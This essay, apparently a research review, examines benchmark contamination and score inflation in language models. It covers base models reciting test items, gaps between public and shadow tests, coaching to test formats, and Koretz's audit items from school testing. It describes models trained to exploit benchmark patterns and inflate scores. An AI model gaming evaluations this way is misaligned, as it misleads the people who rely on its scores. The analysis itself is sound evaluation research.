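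The two models' scores fell by similar amounts, 13.3 and 15.8 points, which could also happen if the changes made the tasks harder. Only the 2.5-point difference between the drops is specific to one model, and with 89 tasks it could easily be chance. Both models may still be overfitted to a similar degree. Testing a model known to be clean would be necessary to distinguish overfitting from harder tasks.

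### Test items in base models

The direct evidence of exposure has become much stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four base models, which have completed their first and largest stage of training but have not yet been turned into assistants. The team let each model keep writing after it answered a test question, as ERNIE did with HumanEval, and counted the other test items it produced. An item counted only if its question, reference answer, and any options or context matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

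| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | GSM8K items reproduced | Average score on the suite | Average with those items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 34.6% of GPQA's main set of graduate-level science questions. These figures probably understate exposure, since a model may have trained on an item without being able to recite it in full. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but this may overstate exposure because WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, and a model can sometimes write one after reading the other.

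Marking the reproduced items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. But ERNIE would still come first if each of the four models could have solved about two thirds of its reproduced items unaided. This is plausible, because the models with few leaks average nearly 80% on the suite. The new ranking is therefore uncertain, though the leak itself is beyond reasonable doubt.

There is less evidence for the title's claim that leakage is accelerating, because the team tested four base models at one point in time and so could not measure a trend. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. In 9 of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while K3 did so in one.

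Some of these rules may be good guesses. In a task on writing four-part harmony, K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but any model could have learned choral singers' customary ranges from textbooks. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the result of an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, cited in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

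### Rare overfitting and growing exposure

The Kaggle results and the leaks in base models seem to conflict. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and co-author of the Kaggle study, has argued for years that benchmarks work better than theory predicts. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and tuned their models on them for years. Even so, models that did better on one benchmark usually did better on others.

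Hardt's claim is about model rankings. Accuracy changes between data sets, even similar ones, as the ImageNet replication showed, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet's size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

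That experiment requires giving every design the same training data, which nobody can do for today's language models. Hardt acknowledges this, and warns in his essay that a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test" and that this threatens the rankings too. According to Quanta Magazine's 2026 profile, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he sees benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

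These results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies examine adaptive overfitting. ERNIE and the SWE-bench models had test material in their training data, and the Kaggle results are not evidence about that kind of exposure. Exposure is the larger worry for current language models because it can raise a score far more than adaptive overfitting can, though adaptive overfitting may still add a few points on small benchmarks.

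Hardt proposes fine-tuning all models on the same practice material before testing them, which would even out their familiarity with a kind of task. But a model that had memorised the test answers would presumably keep that advantage, and evaluators cannot freely fine-tune models whose weights are secret.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested whether private benchmarks saturate less than public ones, as they should if exposure is the main cause, and found no meaningful difference. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score so close together, near the best score anyone has reached, that it can no longer separate them reliably. By their index, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied showed high or very high saturation. They conclude that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark.

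Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to support that conclusion. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, the best possible result for secrecy, Fisher's exact test would have given p = 0.11. The study therefore could not have found a significant benefit from secrecy on the yes-or-no measure of saturation, however large the benefit was.

The index also classes many benchmarks as saturated when they can still distinguish between models. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so 1,000 items count as about 32. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which they class as high. In an ordinary test on all 1,000 items, this 4-point difference would be statistically significant.

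Saturation differs from a public-versus-shadow gap because models that really learn a skill will score near the top on secret items as well as public ones, which Akhtar and colleagues point out is good news. They found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and suggest that years of exposure are responsible, though they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data. Newer models may also just be better. The study therefore gives little reason either to trust private benchmarks or to give up on them.

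### From a gap to intent

Even a large and carefully measured gap shows only that a public score is too high, not that anyone intended it to be. Haimes and colleagues go too far when they conclude from their TruthfulQA results that developers, without meaningful oversight, "*will* game evaluations". They define gaming as any process that opens a systematic gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, which includes accidents, but most readers will take the word as an accusation. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about intent. They allow that test data may have "accidentally leaked" into some models, yet say that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard seem to be "primarily gaming" GSM8K. For both groups of models, the main evidence is a drop on GSM1k.

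A developer who carelessly scraped test items from the web into the training data and one who deliberately trained on the test could produce the same 8-point gap between public and shadow scores. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

Exposure can easily happen by accident, as with SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from popular open-source projects, and anyone training a coding model has good reason to include those projects, their release notes and discussions of their bugs in the training data. OpenAI found exposure in its own model and in its competitors', and says developers have difficulty avoiding it.

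ERNIE's case looks worse, but it is still unclear whether the contamination was deliberate. The model reproduced HumanEval in order, with its typo, so its training data almost certainly contained a copy of the test file, not just scattered discussions of the problems. But copies of public test files are easy to find online, and a developer who did not filter them out could have included one by accident. The leaks were also uneven, at 80.1% for GSM8K and none for MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. Either careless collection or a deliberate choice of benchmarks could produce that pattern.

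The developer's own records would be more informative. They could show how many copies of the test were in the data, whether anyone had removed other benchmarks but left this one in, and when the items entered. Developers usually choose data for the later stages of training much more selectively than general web-crawl text, so a test file there would be harder to explain as an accident. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, into their files so that developers can find and remove those files. If a model can recite the canary, its developer either did not filter for it or used a filter that failed.

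Many cases that fall between accident and deliberate gaming are negligence. Developers have known for years that test items circulate on the web, and there are standard methods for removing text that overlaps with them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to routinely publish a report on how they did this, which would at least show who had tried. Adaptive overfitting involves a deliberate choice to release the version with the best public score, but this is ordinary practice, and the developer may sincerely believe the score. A company that learns of the gap and keeps advertising the public score has a much weaker defence.

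A developer may have gamed a benchmark even if its model shows no gap. One explanation Zhang and colleagues give for the frontier models' results is that these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they saw GSM8K in training. If that is right, a company could train a strong model on every GSM8K answer to raise its score, and the model would do just as well on GSM1k.

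## Construct gaming and why matched shadow items miss it

A system's score can be too high even if no item has leaked and its developers have not picked a lucky version. If they have prepared it for the kind of item the benchmark contains, it will gain as much on the shadow items as on the public ones. The argument that a matched shadow set misses this inflation is short:

1. A matched shadow set has the same format, topic mix, scoring rule and writers' habits as the public track.
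2. Construct gaming raises a score by exploiting exactly those shared features.
3. It therefore raises both scores by about the same amount, and the gap stays near zero.

Flaws in a shared grader inflate both tracks too, since a grader that accepts vague answers will accept them on either one.

### Whole-number triangles

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes a simple case from school testing. A tenth-grade test in Massachusetts had items on Pythagoras's theorem that generally had whole-number answers, so a test preparation book told students to rely on two common ratios between the sides, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples. A student who sees a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 can then answer 10 without knowing anything about squares.

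Suppose a test has 50 public items on the theorem and 25 matched shadow items. All of them have whole-number sides. In each set, four fifths of the items use one of the two ratios and the rest use others, such as 8:15:17. Another 25 items have answers that are not whole numbers. One student understands the theorem, and another has only memorised the two ratios.

| Student | Public items | Matched shadow items | Gap | Answers not whole |
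|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the theorem | 43 of 50 (86%) | 21 of 25 (84%) | 2 points | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Memorised two ratios | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 points | 0 of 25 (0%) |

The student who understands the theorem has the larger gap, though it is less than one shadow item. The first three columns of scores give no reason to suspect the other student, and more shadow items of the same kind would not help. The difference appears only on items that don't fit the memorised ratio, such as a triangle with short sides of 4 and 5. The ratio gives 3, but the hypotenuse is √41, or about 6.4.

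### How well the argument holds

A random split satisfies the first premise automatically, but a shadow set written later shares only the features its writers copied. The TruthfulQA twin, for example, had to reproduce patterns such as the nearly always correct option "I have no comment", so a model that has learned to choose that option scores higher on both sets. If the writers had missed the pattern, the model would have lost its advantage on the new questions, and the gap would have looked like exposure. Careful matching makes a gap easier to interpret, but it also prevents the test from detecting construct gaming.

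The two tracks may also share a feature to slightly different degrees. Suppose the longest of four options is correct in 40% of all the items a benchmark's writers produce but, by chance, in 43% of the 1,000 public items. A system that always picks the longest option would score about 3 points higher on the public items than on the shadow items. That gap is adaptive overfitting on top of construct gaming, and a test with 300 shadow items would usually miss it. The construct gaming has a larger effect but creates no gap, because the writers' habit of making the correct option the longest raises the system's score on both tracks by 15 points over the 25% expected from guessing.

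Several experiments support the conclusion that preparation raises both scores alike. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained small models on 250 of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 without giving them the answers. Each model first practised on a single solved example. It then answered each of the 250 problems many times, and the training rewarded the answer it gave most often. Afterwards the models scored almost the same on the 250 practice problems and the 250 held-out ones. Wang and Heckel reasonably take this as reassurance that their method does not overfit, but it also means that comparing scores on the two halves could not have revealed that the models had practised.

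Researchers at Apple found the same pattern at a much earlier stage of training. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), they selected web pages by similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on them. A model trained without this selection averaged 56.0% on ten standard benchmarks. Selecting pages that resembled the benchmarks' practice questions raised the average to 62.3%, and selecting pages that resembled the actual test questions did almost no better, at 62.4%. Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, in which the trained and untouched halves improved alike, fits this pattern.

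The organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, believe this has happened to their own private tasks. Their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), asserts that systems can now "overfit" a private test set if it is too similar to the public tasks. As evidence, it cites a model that used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours. The model had almost certainly been exposed to such tasks before, but we can't tell how much this raised its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the successor benchmark, suggests how such a gain could arise. If a developer trains a model on an enormous number of generated tasks, almost any private task will be close to one in the training data.

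### Test weights and inference weights

A score depends on many things that a student or system does, such as understanding the question, recalling a formula and writing the answer in the expected form. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, developed a way to separate the improvements that matter from those that only raise the score. They call the things that affect a score, or that people want to infer from it, *performance elements*. In the notation of Koretz and Béguin,

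> ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)
>
> λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

where ζ is the score and πᵢ is performance on element i. The partial derivative λᵢ is the element's *effective test weight*, or how fast the score rises as performance on that element improves and everything else stays the same.

A skill's weight in the score can depend on how good the system already is at other things. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of arithmetic problems but writes only 30% of its answers in a form the grader accepts. If the two are independent, its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. The weight of the answer format is then 0.7, and the weight of solving problems is 0.3. A developer who wants a higher score has reason to start with the format, because improving it by ten points adds 7 points to the score, while the same improvement in arithmetic adds only 3.

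Each element also has an *inference weight*, which is its importance to the construct. Most people who read an arithmetic score would give answer format an inference weight of zero. Other elements matter to the construct but have a test weight of zero because no item covers them. Koretz and Béguin call these implicit elements and point out that a test of a broad subject has a great many.

This notation gives a more exact version of the argument about matched shadow sets. Such a set has the same function f as the public track, so every element has the same weight on both. If wᵢ is the inference weight of element i and Δπᵢ is a small change in performance on it, then

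> change in public score ≈ change in shadow score ≈ Σ λᵢΔπᵢ
>
> change in the construct ≈ Σ wᵢΔπᵢ

The inflation is the difference between the two sums. Comparing the public and shadow tracks cannot reveal it, because it is the same on both. The exception is memory of particular public items, which has a positive weight on the public track and zero weight on the shadow track, so exposure to those items creates a gap between the tracks.

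Nobody can calculate the second sum. Koretz and Béguin acknowledge that inference weights are usually vague and incomplete, since few people who quote a score have decided exactly what they mean by it.

### Reallocation and coaching

Besides cheating, Koretz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preparation that can inflate scores. *Reallocation* means moving teaching time from what the test leaves out to what it covers. *Coaching* means teaching to details of the test that don't matter to the construct, such as its format, scoring rules or frequent use of triangles with whole-number sides.

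An invented software benchmark shows how they differ. Suppose that

> score = 0.8 × Python repair + 0.2 × familiarity with the tests' habits
>
> construct = 0.4 × Python repair + 0.6 × repair in other languages

and that a system starts at 60 on everything, so that the score and the construct are both 60. Its developers then shift their training data towards Python. Python repair rises to 75 and repair in other languages falls to 50. The score goes up by 12 points to 72, while the construct stays at 60. This is reallocation. The system really has become better at repairing Python, and the mistake lies in reading the score as a measure of software repair in general.

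Suppose the developers instead teach the system what the benchmark's tests tend to check, raising that element from 60 to 90. The score rises by 6 points, but the system is no better at repairing anything. This is coaching, and it would mislead even someone who cared only about Python. In both cases, a matched shadow set would show the same rise as the public track.

A result in the Apple study closely parallels reallocation. A model trained on data selected for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on that benchmark but only 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing. A model trained on data selected for all ten benchmarks scored 59.9% on HellaSwag and 48.9% on MMLU. Even ten benchmarks were a narrow target. In a longer training run, the model with data selected for all ten scored highest on them, at 66.5%, compared with 64.8% for a model whose data was selected by a standard method. On 39 other benchmarks,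 the first model averaged 44.2% and the second 46.3%.

Coaching a model can mean training it to prefer long answer options or to end each answer with the phrase that a grader searches for. Koretz and Béguin acknowledge that the line between coaching and reallocation is sometimes unclear. For SWE-bench Verified, extra training on Python repairs would be reallocation, but training on the conventions of the benchmark's 12 projects would be closer to coaching, unless the model's users work on those projects.

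Koretz and Béguin think the core problem is that tests repeat themselves predictably. Test writers sometimes do this for lack of time or imagination, and sometimes on purpose. The Educational Testing Service, which produces the GRE, has worked on templates for generating near-identical items so that different versions of a test are equally hard. Makers of shadow sets also want near-identical items, so that the shadow set is as hard as the public one. But more predictable items are easier to prepare for as well as easier to match.

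### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of preparation affects language models. They define *training on the test task* as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and they do not consider it malpractice. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in the first stage of training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some training text to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mix by testing alternatives on benchmarks.

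The study covered 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted their scores with

> A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is chance accuracy. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

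The team then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark and was no longer significant. Models with more training computation still scored higher, so the correction had not erased all differences between models.

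As a check, the team deliberately created a lead of this kind by training some older models on the practice material. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it. After both groups had a further round of practice, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment kept the questions but changed their format. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC Prize, and HellaSwag normally use "cloze" scoring, where the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without seeing a list of options. The team also tested both benchmarks as multiple-choice questions, and MMLU with cloze scoring.

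| Benchmark | Newer–older difference, cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models were ahead only when they had to choose from a list, so memory of the questions probably doesn't explain their lead. If they had remembered the questions only in multiple-choice form, practice on other questions should not have removed that lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models did better on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they knew more.

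The team did not test the models on a shadow set, but a matched one for MMLU would consist of new multiple-choice questions, on which the newer models should have had about the same lead. On GSM8K, practice could account for an average lead of 19 points, while the biggest drop that Zhang and colleagues found between GSM8K and its privately written counterpart was 8 points.

The size of the correction depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. With their method, which needs only one solved example, accuracy varied by less than a point when they changed the example. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two math tests with different formats, from 0.58 to 0.91, as one would expect if unequal familiarity with the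 formats had been distorting the rankings.

### Rewritten items that inherit a leak

Matched sets miss construct gaming because they share too much with the public track. A shadow set made by rewriting public items can share even more, including the answers, so it can also miss ordinary exposure.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this with 2,048 artificial programming tasks that no amount of ability could solve. Each task showed a meaningless key and four options, and an arbitrary private list determined the correct option for each key. Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half of the tasks and a second on the answers to the other half, then ran both on every task, so each task had one result from an adapter that had seen its answer and one from an adapter that had not.

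Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Singh then renamed the tables and columns in the database tasks and the data fields in the Python tasks. Exposure to the original answers still raised accuracy on the renamed tasks by 2.8 to 5.6 points.

| Model and tasks | Accuracy without exposure | Gain on original tasks | Gain on rewritten tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 3.22 | 3.28 | −0.06 |
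| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 7.20 | 2.80 | 4.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 10.66 | 5.60 | 5.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 4.26 | 4.51 | −0.25 |

The last column is roughly the gap an evaluator would find by using the rewritten tasks as a shadow set, since unexposed models can only guess on either version. The gap is close to zero in two of the four cases, even though the models had trained on the answers.

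The leak carried over because each rewritten task kept the original's key and correct answer. The gap between the halves of a random split would have shown the leak's full effect, because accuracy on the half that an adapter had not seen stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing.

We can infer little about real benchmarks from the sizes of these gains. Real systems can solve many items unaided, so a leak has less to add, but they may also learn a method from a leaked solution, which they cannot do from an arbitrary label. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each condition, so the results do not show how much the gains vary between training runs. In Opoku and Banahene's more realistic experiment with arithmetic problems, 19 of the 25 points gained from a leak remained after rewording.

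### Is practice gaming or learning?

Researchers disagree about whether preparing a model for a type of task is legitimate. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and says it "targets the task level to deceive the evaluation". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who did this were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do it. The word "deceive" assumes an intention that scores cannot reveal, and most of these practices also make models more useful. But the comparison with athletes works only if everyone has had the same chance to prepare, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want to give every model the same practice.

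I think much of this disagreement is about what people want to conclude from a score.

A buyer who needs a model for school arithmetic has no reason to mind that it was trained on 600,000 practice problems, because the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K was real for anyone using them as released. But the uncorrected scores would mislead someone who wants to know how fast the field is advancing. After the correction, the improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computation was only about a sixth as large. MMLU is a clearer case of inflation, because people read it as a test of knowledge, and with cloze scoring the newer models showed hardly any more knowledge than the older ones.

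Practice can also make a score more accurate. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, allows that coaching is desirable in the rare case where a format is so unusual that students would otherwise score too low. Wang and Heckel found something similar with Gemma-3-1B, a small model that at first scored 21.9% on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, worse than guessing. After practice with one solved case and no other answers, it scored 42.3%, so the first score clearly understated what it could do.

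The number of benchmarks targeted also matters. When the Apple researchers selected training data for the 39 other benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0% on the ten it had not targeted, slightly above the standard method's 64.8%. In smaller runs, going from one targeted benchmark to five brought no improvement on those ten, but adding more after that did. Targeting many different benchmarks seems to build general ability, while targeting only a few comes at the expense of everything else.

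That expense is the best argument for treating narrow preparation as a problem, even when nobody has cheated. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified game in which an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks and a developer trains for the highest score. If the set omits some tasks that matter to society, the model that scores highest can be worse for society than another the developer could have built. They note that this problem remains "even with perfect contamination controls". Drawing fresh tasks from the same source each round does not solve it, because the developer gradually learns what the source produces.

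Giving every model the same practice would remove much of the advantage, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that this takes substantial fine-tuning and that suitable material may not exist. Evaluators also can't easily compensate for a developer's private practice data, because only the developer can give it to the other models. When a system's weights are secret, evaluators have to change the items instead.

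## Audit items that depart from the public pattern

An *audit item* tests the same ability as the public items but deliberately breaks their predictable patterns, so it can reveal construct gaming that a matched shadow set misses. The triangles without whole-number answers are an example.

Educational testers came to this idea after decades of comparing whole tests with each other, though they had known about the problem for even longer. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised tests, that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction".

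### Checking one test against another

The simplest audit is a second test that nobody has much reason to prepare for. US states test nearly all their students in certain grades every year, and schools can face penalties for poor results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme, tests samples of students in similar subjects with much less at stake. If a state's gains on its own test are real, most of them should also appear on NAEP.

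*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as those on NAEP. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores did not rise. In New York, the average eighth-grade mathematics score on the state test rose nearly seven times as much in the test's first three years as the state's NAEP average did over the four-year period that included them. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents said publicly that the state results were misleading.

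These are extreme cases, and the average discrepancy is much smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state and NAEP trends between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years, and found that state trends were higher by about 0.05 standard deviations per two years. An earlier study of 26 states, which it cites, found a difference of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005. At the 0.05 rate, a state's own scores would rise by 0.25 standard deviations over ten years if it kept the same test and its NAEP scores stayed flat. An average student would appear to move from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of the original distribution.

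The comparison is much better at detecting inflation across many states than in any one state. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject. If these were simple random samples, the change between two such samples would have a standard error of 0.034 standard deviations, so a discrepancy of 0.05 in a single state could easily arise by chance. The true error is larger because NAEP selects schools first and then students within them. reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP changes reflects real differences between states.

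Koretz and Béguin list other weaknesses. NAEP covers only a few grades and not every year, its scores are on a different scale, and the two programmes may exclude different students. Students may also not try very hard on a test they know has no consequences, though this would affect the trend only if their effort changed over time.

The two tests also cover somewhat different material, so a state's students may have learned more of what the state test covers and less of what NAEP covers. Whether the resulting gap counts as inflation depends on what people take the state score to mean.

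### Defining the construct first

A panel convened by NAEP's governing board once tried to avoid that question. The newly passed No Child Left Behind Act made state tests the basis for federal penalties, and the panel had to decide how NAEP should be used to check them. It concluded that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways. Under that rule, a tiny NAEP gain would have confirmed a state gain of any size.

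Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the state test with what the test was supposed to measure. Suppose students can solve algebra problems only when given four options, and parents take the score to mean that their children can do algebra. An audit should then detect the effect of the format, so the difference in format can't excuse the discrepancy.

They therefore say that defining the construct is the essential first step in designing an audit. The same applies to benchmarks for AI systems. For a benchmark of Python repairs, Java items belong in the audit only if its makers say it measures software repair in general. Makers who decide this only after seeing the results can explain away any gap they dislike.

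### Audit items inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, which mix audit items into the main test to avoid the problems of a separate one. The same students answer both kinds of item on the same day, with the same reasons to try.

They distinguish two kinds of audit items. *Content audit items* cover material that matters to the construct but that the regular items leave out, such as a neglected part of geometry, and can detect reallocation towards tested topics. *Style audit items* cover the same material as the regular items but present it differently, and can detect coaching on incidental features. For example, if the regular items always show graphs of lines with positive slopes, a style audit item could show one with a negative slope.

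Changing an item's style can make it harder even for people who have had no coaching. Koretz and Béguin describe an experiment with GRE mathematics items. Close variants, which shared both content and style with an original item, were generally easier than items that shared only its content. Items that looked like the original but tested something else were harder still, perhaps because the familiar look distracted people from the new content.

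Testers therefore need a baseline for how much harder the audit items are for people who have not prepared for the regular ones. The five designs that Koretz and Béguin propose differ mainly in how they obtain this baseline.

| Design | When audit items enter | Source of the baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit | In the first year, with the same items kept each year | First-year results, before coaching begins | Nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, and the audit items become familiar |
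| Rotating audit | Several sets in the first year, then a different one each year | First-year results | Needs more items, and writers still have to guess the patterns |
| Late audit | After two or more years | None, so testers compare groups of students or schools | Cannot measure overall inflation from before the audit began |
| Early and late audit | In the first year and again later | The early items link the late ones to the original scale | Takes up more of the test |
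| Late audit with outside students | At any time | Students elsewhere, who have not prepared for this test, answer both kinds of item | The outside students may have a different curriculum or little reason to try |

Benchmark makers can get the early baseline fairly easily by scoring strong models on both kinds of item before publishing anything. Scoring clean reference models later is similar to testing outside students, except that students can lose interest in a test that has no consequences.

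Writers of a late audit can study several years of past tests and the preparation books that coach students for them, but they lack a baseline. Koretz and Béguin's solution is to check whether the difference between regular and audit scores is larger in groups that probably had more test preparation. An earlier study in Kentucky took a similar approach without purpose-built audit items, comparing new questions with reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were modestly harder relative to the reused ones in schools with larger score gains. The study found no such relationship in reading.

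Koretz and Béguin think it is impractical to make the whole test unpredictable, because that would require too many new tasks and make it hard to compare scores between years.

### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran the first trials of audit items in New York's mathematics tests for grades 4, 7 and 8. The NAEP comparison had already shown severe score inflation there, so the trials were meant to test whether audit items could detect it.

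In Study A, the team put six audit items into each form of a separate field test, which the state used to try out new questions. Random samples of students took each form, but the samples were small, and the students had little reason to try hard. In Study B, the team put audit items into the real statewide tests, with at most four per student. The state then responded to the inflation by lengthening its tests and adding questions on parts of the curriculum standards that it had never tested. The team treated these questions as audit items in Study C. This gave them far more students and more audit items per student, though the state's contractor had chosen the items.

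For their own audit items, the team looked for places where the test was narrower than the mathematics it was supposed to represent. They found four kinds:

- topics in the frameworks of NAEP or Massachusetts that New York's standards left out
- standards that the state had never tested
- standards with such narrow wording that they almost dictated the question
- standards that the items covered only in part, such as a standard on both rotating and enlarging shapes whose items only ever asked about rotation

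This was a late audit, so nobody knew how hard the audit items would have been without coaching. The team therefore split students into two groups and compared them: those who had scored up to three points below the pass mark the previous year, and everyone else. Schools had to get students over that mark, so teachers had the most to gain from coaching those just below it. Earlier research found that such students made more progress than others on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones.

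This comparison is a difference-in-differences, like the one with reference models. Suppose students just below the pass mark get 70% of the regular items and 55% of the audit items right, while other students get 80% and 70%. The differences are 15 and 10 points. If the audit items are 10 points harder for everyone, the first group's extra 5 points need another explanation.

The team kept a form only if at least 5% of the variation in students' differences appeared to be real rather than noise. Even by this lenient standard, they dropped nearly half the forms. With four audit items, one lucky guess raises a student's audit score by 25 percentage points.

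| Grade | Usable forms | Was the difference larger for students just below the pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Yes, significantly so in all seven |
| 7 | 2 | Yes, in both |
| 8 | 4 | Yes in one, no in another, and no clear pattern in the other two |

In Study C, the largest of the three, fourth and seventh graders from poor families also had larger differences. Among fourth graders, that effect was about a third as large as the effect of being just below the pass mark.

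The fourth-grade results are encouraging, since independent groups of students took the seven forms and the pattern appeared every time. But coaching isn't the only explanation. As with the ImageNet classifiers, extra difficulty usually lowers strong test-takers' scores less than average test-takers' scores. A harder item might lower an average student's chance of success from 73% to 50% but a strong student's only from 95% to 88%, even if nobody coached either student. The regressions included students' race, family income and whether they were just below the pass mark, but not their earlier scores. Some of the effect could therefore come from comparing average students with stronger ones.

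### Why some audit items found nothing

The null results are at least as useful for designing an audit. Most of the seventh-grade audit items were hardly more difficult than the regular ones. Koretz and colleagues had kept many of the changes small so that a difference in scores would have few explanations other than coaching. They concluded that some items were probably too similar to the regular ones to detect coaching.

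The eighth-grade part of Study C failed for another reason. The audit items gave fairly consistent scores, but students did about as well on them as on the rest of the test. The state had just revised its tests, and the regular items had generally become harder. Koretz and colleagues suspect that the regular items had also become less predictable, so that the audit items no longer stood out, which would make the absence of a gap a good sign about the test.

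The items on topics outside New York's standards differed most from the regular test, but in fourth grade they produced the weakest effects in both studies that used them, possibly because few teachers had covered those topics. If neither coached nor uncoached students know the material, both groups do badly, and comparing them reveals little about coaching.

Most of these problems would be smaller for an AI benchmark. Koretz and colleagues blame their lack of statistical power mainly on the small number of audit items they could fit into a school test, but a model can answer a thousand such items. Benchmark makers lack, however, an equivalent of the students just below the pass mark. The closest substitute might be to compare models whose developers advertise their scores on the benchmark with models whose developers have never reported one.

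### Objections and lack of adoption

Critics have questioned whether test preparation is what inflates school scores. *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence "less than abundant" and objects that it rests largely on an old study of an unnamed school district with unnamed tests. It also criticises researchers for ruling out deliberate cheating by educators.

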